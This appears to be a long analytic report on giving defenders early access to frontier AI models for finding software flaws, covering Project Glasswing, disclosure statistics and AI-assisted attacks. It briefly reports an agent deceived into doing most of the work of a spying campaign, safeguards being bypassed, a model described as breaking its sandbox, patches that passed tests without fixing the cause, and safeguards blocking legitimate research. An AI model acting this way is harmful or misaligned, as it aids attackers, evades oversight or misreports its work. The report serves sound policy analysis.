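The part before the plus sign covers patches that are ready before the head start ends, and comes to 0.716. The part after it covers later patches and adds 0.023. The total is about 0.74, nearly as good as if the attacker had never got the new model.

The hospital is worse off because its technicians installed the patch 110 days (about 3.6 months) after the original report. The table shows the probability that the patch is in place before an attacker finds the flaw.

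| Head start | Patch in place after 1 month | Patch in place after 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 2 months | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 4 months | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 12 months | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Defenders who patch quickly get most of the benefit of a head start in its first two months, but the hospital gets little from those months because it hasn't installed any patches by then. Extending the head start from six months to twelve helps the hospital less than cutting its patching time from 3.6 months to one.

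### Which assumptions carry the result?

The rate at which attackers rediscover flaws matters most. At the rate Lbath and colleagues cite, 5.7% a year or roughly 0.5% a month, a defender who patches within a month would have about a 99% chance of success without a head start. The case for giving defenders the most capable models first therefore depends on AI making attackers much faster. The rise in reported flaws makes that plausible, but nobody has measured the new rate.

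Someone also has to search the software. If the only people examining a small library still search at the old rate of 0.1, a six-month head start raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.34, well short of 0.74. Giving a model to large companies does not help protect code that none of them uses or examines.

The calculation also keeps p fixed, but receiving many reports at once can slow patching. Anthropic recognised this after six months of Glasswing. Its partners had found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws had become easier, but the work that followed had not kept up. If early access doubles both the number of reports and the time each takes to fix, defenders can lose much of the head start it gives them.

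Finally, software usually has more than one flaw, and an attacker may need only one. Of ten flaws like the one in the example, attackers would on average get to seven in time if both sides had the new model at once. Giving defenders the model six months early would reduce that to two or three, which is a large improvement but may not be enough to keep attackers out.

### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice more fully, as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release a new AI model to both sides at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both.

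The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds, each taking one action per round. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work out an exploit from the shipped patch. Each action except shipping succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

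When the attacker uses an exploit, the defender loses up to one point, in proportion to the share of users who haven't patched, and the attacker gains the same amount. The developer's payoff is the defender's result, minus a small penalty for the defender's actions and a fixed penalty for every week the attacker has to wait. The weekly penalty represents the money and other benefits a developer gives up by delaying a release.

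Landolt and colleagues found that giving both sides better models barely helped the defender. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's result improved only from −13.79 to −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's result improved to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. With two flaws and the assumed costs, the developer did best by giving the defender exclusive access for 24 weeks. With one flaw, the best period was 12 weeks.

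At Mythos Preview's success rates, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview finishes first. At GPT-4o's rates, the defender also finishes first, in about 35 weeks compared with the attacker's 39. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but by their own numbers those extra steps don't put the attacker ahead with GPT-4o, the oldest model. The advantage also depends on newer models having improved more at writing exploits than at the defender's tasks.

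Landolt and colleagues estimated those rates rather than measuring them, by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and judge from benchmark results. When they varied the estimates at random, early access for the defender remained the best choice in 80–95% of trials, depending on which two models they compared. The general result is therefore fairly robust to errors in individual estimates, but less so to a mistake shared by all five simulated experts.

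The figure of 168 days deserves much less weight. It depends on the cost of delay, which the researchers could not estimate from public data. They chose a value from the range in which the decision was not obvious. The game also has only one developer, which decides when the attacker gets its model. In reality, a competitor can end the head start at any time. Landolt and colleagues list competition between developers as future work.

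One of their secondary results is useful to organisations such as the hospital. When there were two flaws and users installed patches slowly, as many as 54% of the attacker's exploits came from studying patches. None did once patches reached all users in a little over two weeks. A head start for the people who write patches therefore helps much more if everyone else installs them quickly.

### How long does a head start last?

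The best public measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the closed Opus 4.6, released that February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open-weight models were thus four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

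AISI regards the result from the ranges as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. These models had caught up with the systems that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but AISI warned that they might take longer to match the large jump of April 2026.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and by November one of them seemed to have one. The parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges, became public on November 4, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With a head start of four to seven months, the probability in the table above is 0.70 to 0.75 for those who patch in a month and 0.40 to 0.55 for the hospital.

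Developers of open-weight models can take some precautions. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, so the reduction may not last.

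Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

These measurements describe what ordinary criminals can get. A government with its own AI industry may have a strong model before anyone publishes one, or may steal one. Early access gives defenders little or no head start against such an attacker.

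### Can vetting keep attackers out?

Asking users what they intend is not enough. In 2025, operators whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state convinced its coding agent that the agent was doing defensive security tests. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. Checking identities is a sensible response, though a state can set up a convincing company or steal a real one's login.

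The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of its account during a six-month head start. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one loses control is about 5%. With 2,000, it is 86%. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and with that many users, some misuse is close to certain.

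A stolen account is less serious than a stolen model, because the developer can monitor the account and close it within hours or days. Someone who stole the model's parameters could keep using them indefinitely. Wide access can therefore be reasonable even if vetting sometimes fails, as long as the developer monitors how accounts are used.

The public version of the model is probably a bigger weakness. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to release a model of this class to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. According to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, someone then found a way around the safeguards, which led the US government to step in on June 12. If a determined attacker could do the same, the head start that began in April lasted about two months.

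### Was the best model already public?

Critics of Glasswing can point out that GPT-5.5, which became generally available about two weeks after the project began, performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Restricting Mythos Preview when a similar model is available may only inconvenience its users.

The two models differed more on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview completed far more exploits than GPT-5.5. The testers had also switched off safeguards, whereas the public version of GPT-5.5 refused many of the same requests. So Anthropic's restriction kept some capability from attackers, but after April the defenders' head start depended largely on OpenAI's safeguards, which Anthropic did not control. A single developer can give defenders a long head start only when it is far ahead of its competitors.

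Many defenders don't need the strongest model. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems with his personal website in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. Many of the problems were probably harmless by themselves, and his company sells the model, but they included wrong settings and outdated code of the kind that organisations often neglect. Since attackers still rely heavily on unpatched systems and default passwords, a hospital could gain more from using an ordinary model now than from waiting for approval to use a better one.

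### Large firms, small firms and independent researchers

All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners are based in the US, and most are very large. Starting with them makes sense because their patches reach the most users, including hospitals in other countries. But some partners also sell security products, and early access gives them an advantage, unrelated to public safety, over smaller competitors.

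Small organisations find it harder to use the most capable models than to get permission to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe poorly funded organisations with old systems that face better-equipped attackers but can't make use of AI defences. A free account won't help a water company with no security staff. OpenAI's offer of training and technical help addresses this better than credits alone, and so does putting the models into products that these organisations already have.

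Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because they find many of the flaws that vendors fix. Glasswing accepted only organisations. Anthropic says the conservative safeguards on its public models block most security work, and its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, acknowledged that Fable 5 would block some legitimate work too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Researchers without approval may therefore have fallen behind approved competitors.

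Defenders' access has improved since then. OpenAI accepts individuals, and Anthropic now takes applications from qualifying security professionals. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, some of the earlier blocking hurt defenders without stopping attackers.

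### The withdrawal of June 2026

Defenders outside the US learned in June that they could lose access overnight. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, in the US or abroad, access to its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the affected models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that relied on the models had to stop in the middle of their work.

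A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International users got Fable back on July 1, with tighter safeguards. Legal commentators called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model, rather than shipments of chips or copies of a model's parameters. The government had published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

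Withdrawing a model doesn't undo patches that defenders have already installed, so losing it for three weeks did relatively little harm to those who use it to search for old flaws. Such a loss is much more serious for an organisation that uses the model all day to sort security alerts. The episode is therefore a better argument for keeping a second supplier than for refusing early access.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup. They compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system because the US could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. Most countries cannot train a leading AI model, but they can run an open-weight one on local computers. That backup would currently leave a country about four to seven months behind, and it relies mostly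 on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models.

US decisions still affect who gets the strongest models. In August, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos alongside US government partners and focusing on critical infrastructure, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI said in September that it intended to extend its subsidised access to partner countries within weeks.

### Who profits from the alarm?

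Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers need enormous investment and have launched products alongside frightening claims, especially about hacking. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, a month after it announced Glasswing. Anthropic's $100 million in credits was worth 25 times its cash donations, and partners could spend the credits only on its model. OpenAI's $1 billion also consists largely of its own products and services.

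In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that such warnings create publicity but thought this one was justified. He cited maintainers of Linux and curl, who were not selling a model and had noticed in the preceding weeks that AI-written reports had become good. AISI's tests then confirmed a large increase in ability. Because a company can profit from a true warning, outside evidence is a better way to judge the warning than the company's motives.

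The financial interest is more troubling when the same company chooses who gets protection. By early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios, and the company had to choose between them without public rules. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work. The US executive order on AI goes partly in that direction, since developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but it gives foreign hospitals and water companies no say. A body that published its criteria, accepted applications from other countries and heard appeals would be fairer, though developers would still have to agree to supply the models.

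## What has early access changed so far?

Large software companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview have disclosed and patched far more flaws than before. Nobody has yet shown that attackers break in less often as a result. The best evidence on both points comes from Mosk, whose November 2026 study of Project Glasswing covers the companies with access, the independent researchers who used to search their software for flaws, and the attackers.

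### How the study works

Mosk collected 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE number, and those 720 appear only in China's national database. The records show whose product each flaw affected and often who found it. Two catalogues, from CISA and the security firm VulnCheck, show whether attackers used the flaw.

Thirteen of the firms had early access: Glasswing's twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares their disclosures in the six months before and after the launch with those of 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of routers. Looking only at the change in the thirteen firms' disclosures would mislead, because other firms were also finding more flaws. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese firms since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing later.

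This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. The following numbers are invented.

| | Flaws per month before | Flaws per month after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access | 20 | 60 | ×3 |
| Firms without access | 10 | 15 | ×1.5 |

The firms with access disclosed 60 flaws a month. They would have disclosed 30 if their disclosures had grown only as fast as those of the other firms. By this method, access doubled the number of disclosures, but that estimate is right only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the model.

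Mosk's calculation does the same for all 280 firms and 12 months at once:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm discloses in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences in size between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm. Access is 1 if a firm has the model that month and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to N keeps months with no flaws in the calculation, because zero has no logarithm. Ignoring the added 1, access multiplies disclosures by e^β. In the invented table, β would be about 0.69, so e^β would be about 2.

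Mosk estimates about 120% more disclosures than expected (β = 0.784). The margin of error is wide because there are only 13 firms. A test based on the variation among them gives a 95% interval from roughly 40% to 240%.

### More flaws, including serious ones

Before the launch, firms in the Glasswing group each disclosed about 29 flaws a month, and the estimated increase since then is about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those whose potential damage scores above the median, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an outsider can exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as flaws that crash a program. The increase therefore included serious flaws and kinds that are harder for AI.

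Mosk checked whether the firms were publishing a backlog of old reports by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. This suggests that the flaws were newly discovered, but a firm that finds a flaw itself may reserve the number only once the patch is ready, so the gap could be short even for an old discovery.

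Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But outsiders' reports to the same firms also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month, and account for more of the total increase. Mosk treats outside researchers as having no access to Mythos Preview. A few may have worked for other organisations in Glasswing, but most of the extra reports must have other causes, such as better public AI models.

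Experienced outsiders behaved differently from newcomers. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, based on researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop working. Mosk concludes that they moved to software where they did not have to compete with the model, which would spread some of the benefit to firms without access.

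The percentages make the move look larger than it is, because most researchers report few flaws. Even for those who had done more than half their work on Glasswing code, the drop is about one flaw every two years. Their reports to these firms had also been declining gradually during 2025, so part of the drop may be unrelated to Glasswing.

### Was repair any slower?

Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to ship patches for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports from researchers and passes them to vendors. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The median time from disclosure to fix also stayed at one day for Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users.

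These measurements leave out flaws that haven't been patched yet. If a company patches the easy flaws promptly and delays the hard ones, its record will look fine until the hard ones are counted.

Mosk says that the study also does not observe when users install patches, so its results concern the software that vendors ship, not the software that people run. The study provides no evidence that delays like the hospital's 65 days have shortened.

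### How much of the increase comes from early access?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, which are some of the richest software companies in the world and would probably have adopted any new AI tool early. Mosk looked for signs that their disclosures were already growing faster than those of the Chinese firms and found none between October 2025 and February 2026. Mosk also found no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier. The estimate stays at about 100% when the analysis allows for the Glasswing group's own rising trend in disclosures.

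A harder problem is that Chinese firms were cut off from Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. One of these, Claude Opus 4.6, was released to the public elsewhere in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. When Mosk counts the period since February separately, the part of the increase attributed to Mythos Preview falls by about half.

| Comparison | Extra disclosures by Glasswing firms |
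|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk lists by name | about 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with the effect of Opus 4.6 taken out | about 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about 40% |

The comparison in the last row comes closest to isolating early access, because those 26 firms could use every public model. It is also the least certain, and one of Mosk's two tests cannot rule out chance. The comparison has to end in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June. Even against Chinese firms, the increase was only about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second, so the low figure in the last row partly reflects the short period.

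Glasswing's launch partners had a head start of only a couple of months over software companies like Oracle. Oracle disclosed about 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 718 from June to September. It was not a Glasswing launch partner, but it was an early partner in OpenAI's Daybreak, so it is unclear which model found the flaws.

Chinese law is another difference between the groups. It requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bars researchers from publishing details before a patch exists. Unchanging rules would not distort a comparison of growth rates, but a new clampdown after April 2026 would make the Glasswing firms look better than they were. Mosk argues that a clampdown would have pushed more disclosures through foreign bodies that issue CVE numbers without the vendor's help. The share of disclosures going through those bodies stayed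 almost the same, at 63% before the launch and 61% after, while Chinese vendors published more flaws themselves. Public data cannot show whether the authorities kept some flaws out of every database.

A model that uses the raw counts gives a larger effect than the main model, so adding 1 to each count did not exaggerate the gap between the groups. This was also a concern because most of the Chinese firms disclose almost nothing, and adding 1 to a count close to zero hides growth.

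Early access probably raised disclosures, but "more than doubled" describes the combined effect of several strong models, a large budget for using them and a public deadline, which US firms had and Chinese firms lacked. The effect of Mythos Preview alone was probably smaller.

### A smaller share, but the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, mostly because of a drop in zero-days. But Mosk found no detectable change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the Glasswing firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

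Suppose attackers use 2 of the 100 flaws that a company discloses. The company then gets a better model and finds and discloses 200 more flaws that no attacker knew about. Attackers still use only 2, so the share of disclosed flaws they use falls from 2% to 0.67%, even though the company's customers suffer as many attacks as before.

The fall in the share of zero-days is close to automatic. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas models can find flaws by reading code. Adding the flaws that models find this way must lower the share of zero-days even if attackers behave as before. Mosk also makes this point, and calls the fall suggestive rather than established.

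The number would fall if defenders were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, and it may still fall. Even a large drop would be hard to see this early, because before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and these firms have only about four zero-days a month. Mosk's estimate for flaws exploited within three months is compatible with anything from about 68% fewer to 38% more.

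The unchanged number is some reassurance, because each disclosure gives attackers a clue. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and a forecasting system that scores every new CVE rated the extra flaws just as likely to attract attackers as the earlier ones. Yet attackers left the extra flaws alone in the first three months. One explanation is that attackers can use only so many flaws at a time and pick the most profitable. If so, the reassurance will last only until AI lets them use more.

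The Chinese comparison is especially weak on this question because researchers notice attacks on Chinese products so late. The figures below cover flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, before the launch.

| Whose software | Exploited by October 28, 2026 | Of those, already exploited when published | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 2.39% | 57% | 0 |
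| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 1.42% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 1.61% | 25% | 175 |
| All other firms | 1.49% | 41% | 17 |

During the main comparison period, Mosk found only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers had exploited within three months, so a few late discoveries could change the result.

### What Anthropic, Epoch AI and Mozilla counted

Most of the flaws the model has found are not yet in public records. On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms is only about 470 extra disclosures a month, across all severities. The two counts cover different organisations, but much of the gap exists because most of the 10,000 flaws had not been made public, and many were still waiting for someone to check or patch them.

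The 10,000 figure is also a count of what organisations believed they had found. In Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects, only 62% of the supposedly serious flaws that reviewers checked were both real and serious. If the same share applied to the partners' figure, they would have found about 6,200 serious flaws, still a large number for a few weeks' work. One partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

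The increase in vulnerabilities found later appeared in public disclosures too. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. We can't tell from these counts which model caused the increase, because by then OpenAI was also paying for large searches and many more companies had joined in.

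According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla judged the new model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

The "ten times" figure depends on what is counted. According to the security company Intel 471, Opus 4.6 identified 112 issues in the earlier two-week collaboration, and 22 of them received CVE numbers. The 271 is about twelve times the 22, but only about two and a half times the 112. Anthropic also doesn't say how much more time or money Mozilla spent on the second search. Code that has already been searched thoroughly also has less left to find, which may be why the same model found so little in curl.

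Mozilla's case is encouraging because Mozilla fixed the flaws and browsers usually update automatically, so a fix can reach most users within days.

### How attackers use what is disclosed

More than 100,000 CVEs had been published by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. For everyone outside the Glasswing firms, the rise in disclosures may therefore have come with more attacks, although better detection could explain some of the increase.

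It is unknown whether attackers have become faster since Glasswing's launch. Mosk found only five flaws in Glasswing firms' products from after the launch that attackers first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, which is too few for an estimate. Mosk also found that the typical exploited flaw in these products was already under attack on the day it became public, so no patch could have arrived in time. Research that Mosk cites found that zero-days then stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34.

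Several widely reported times instead measure how fast intruders move once an attack has begun. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber work, said that attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how common this was, so the record time shows what is possible but gives little evidence of what a typical victim faces.

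### Confirmed AI attacks, and what remains supposition

At the start of 2026, Microsoft reported that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, such as phishing messages, while choosing the targets and keeping control themselves. By the autumn, attackers were using AI agents inside victims' networks. ARTEX was built for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weak points. The FBI warned in November that several groups had been using it in real attacks since at least August.

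Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six of these groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, which Microsoft's naming system marks as Chinese and North Korean, respectively. Microsoft says the six groups used the tool to speed up work they were already doing. Its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that adoption is uneven even within one country.

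The most detailed case is an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider, which Maniath and Jasmin (2026) described for Microsoft on December 1 in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*. The attackers got in through a web application specific to the provider. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attackers were reading subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and within 13 minutes they had placed their own programs on three more servers. Whenever a step failed, they quickly tried another way.

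There is good evidence that AI was involved, because the hijacked servers were communicating with an internet address that hosted the control page of CyberStrikeAI, another AI tool made for penetration testing. How much of the attack the AI carried out is unclear. Microsoft said the link "doesn't show how each action was performed", or how the operator and the AI divided the work, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The attack's speed doesn't settle the question, since a skilled person with prepared scripts can also move fast. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other intrusions, including at a government body and a national rail operator, though similar habits are weaker evidence of AI use than a control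 page.

Otto also reports links between ARTEX and breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests. These links don't show how the attackers first got in or whether they would have succeeded without ARTEX.

The confirmed cases so far mostly show familiar attacks carried out faster. Microsoft called the techniques used at the internet provider largely familiar. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes another campaign, in which attackers used ARTEX to search public code for login keys that programmers had left there by mistake. This method requires no software flaw. Ankura's *Malware Activity*, a digest of security incidents, covers two AI-assisted intrusions in which the attackers used neither new malware nor zero-days. According to Paubox, most of the AI-assisted malware that the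 telecoms company Verizon studied for its 2026 report on data breaches copied well-established methods. These reports do not establish that criminals are already using AI to find new flaws in widely used software on a large scale, though this is plausible given what the models can do in tests.

This limits what Glasswing could have prevented. No patch from Microsoft or Google would have repaired the internet provider's own web application or cancelled a leaked key. The same is true of the hospital's booking application, which only its supplier is likely to search for flaws. Giving the best models to the makers of operating systems and browsers helps protect the software everyone shares, but many attackers get in through systems that belong to a single organisation.

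The FBI's response concentrates on that layer. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the bureau's Countershift campaign began on November 30 and runs until March 1, with help from CISA and the NSA. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and the campaign is open to businesses of any size, utilities and local governments. Its six aims include stopping the theft of passwords and keys built into software, using AI to block very fast break-ins, and helping organisations keep working during an attack. For the hospital, that last aim could mean having a way to book appointments on paper while its technicians rebuild the server.

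## Why do reported flaws pile up, and how should they be disclosed?

AI models now report flaws in open-source software several times faster than maintainers patch them. Anthropic (2026) states on its public dashboard that by November 2, 2026, it had sent maintainers 5,087 reports from its own searches and knew of patches for 629. Finding flaws and drafting patches now take little effort, but checking, releasing and installing still depend largely on people. The backlog has also divided maintainers over whether to keep reported flaws secret.

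### From report to installed patch

Someone has to confirm each report. A model can help by supplying an input that triggers the flaw, but a person usually decides whether it matters. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce its models' findings and rate their severity. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of people who can validate findings. The service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them.

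On November 5, the maintainers of curl, who had signed up, received 45 reports in one email. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that after several days' work the maintainers accepted five as security flaws, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report described the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it described.

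Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. This helps reconcile it with curl's experience, where 91% of the reports pointed to a real problem but only 11% to a security flaw. The model rarely invented a bug, but it often exaggerated how serious one was, and the maintainers had to work out which reports were exaggerated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found the same tendency across many projects. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, so a second opinion from outside the project may not correct the exaggeration.

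Duplicate reports take up time too. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote in May that AI reports had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. His note, which GamingOnLinux (2026) reproduces, describes people spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug was fixed a month ago. A model can compare reports quickly, but if it wrongly matches two of them, a genuine flaw could be discarded.

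AI has made it faster to draft patches, at least for simple flaws. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, cites research systems whose patches pass the available tests for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complicated real flaws to patch. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates, and their patches often blocked only some of the known exploits or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers picked hard cases and stronger models have come out since, so an average patch today is probably better. At curl, a few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more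 often a maintainer had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open 13 days after the email.

Fixes then have to be released, often in more than one release. In a weekly note of October 9, Stenberg describes adapting fixes for 24 flaws to three older versions of curl that the project still supports. That was a curl record for the number of flaws in one release cycle.

Organisations were falling behind on installing patches even before the current wave of reports. According to Verizon figures cited by Sistany, in 2025 they fully patched 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. Their security teams still closed a typical case in nine days, but their workload had grown by 78% and they reached a smaller share of it. The large vendors in Mosk's study shipped patches no more slowly than before, so the worst delays are probably among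 the volunteers who write fixes and the organisations that install them.

### What the disclosure ledger counts

Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Each entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the details of the flaw, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered those details. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security company VulnCheck went through the ledger in November. Of the 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed, another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, and 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them. The rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

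The dashboard, which Anthropic last updated on November 2, gives 629 patched flaws instead of 217. "Reported" means only that Anthropic has sent a report. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Those 3,225 may include false alarms. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reported findings. "Patched upstream" means the maintainers have released a fix since receiving the report, whether or not they replied. Users may not have installed the fix.

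"Fixed" seems to mean something narrower than "patched". In September, Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 entries marked fixed, and the ledger names a project only when the period of secrecy ends. The 217 are therefore probably flaws that maintainers have patched and Anthropic has made public, while the other 412 patched flaws are still secret.

The apparent rate of patching depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 more fixes between September and November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's number of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629. VulnCheck also divides its 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates to get 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. They had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, which is still low. Cornelißen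 (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also leaves out whatever Anthropic's partners find and patch in their own products.

### How fast the backlog grows

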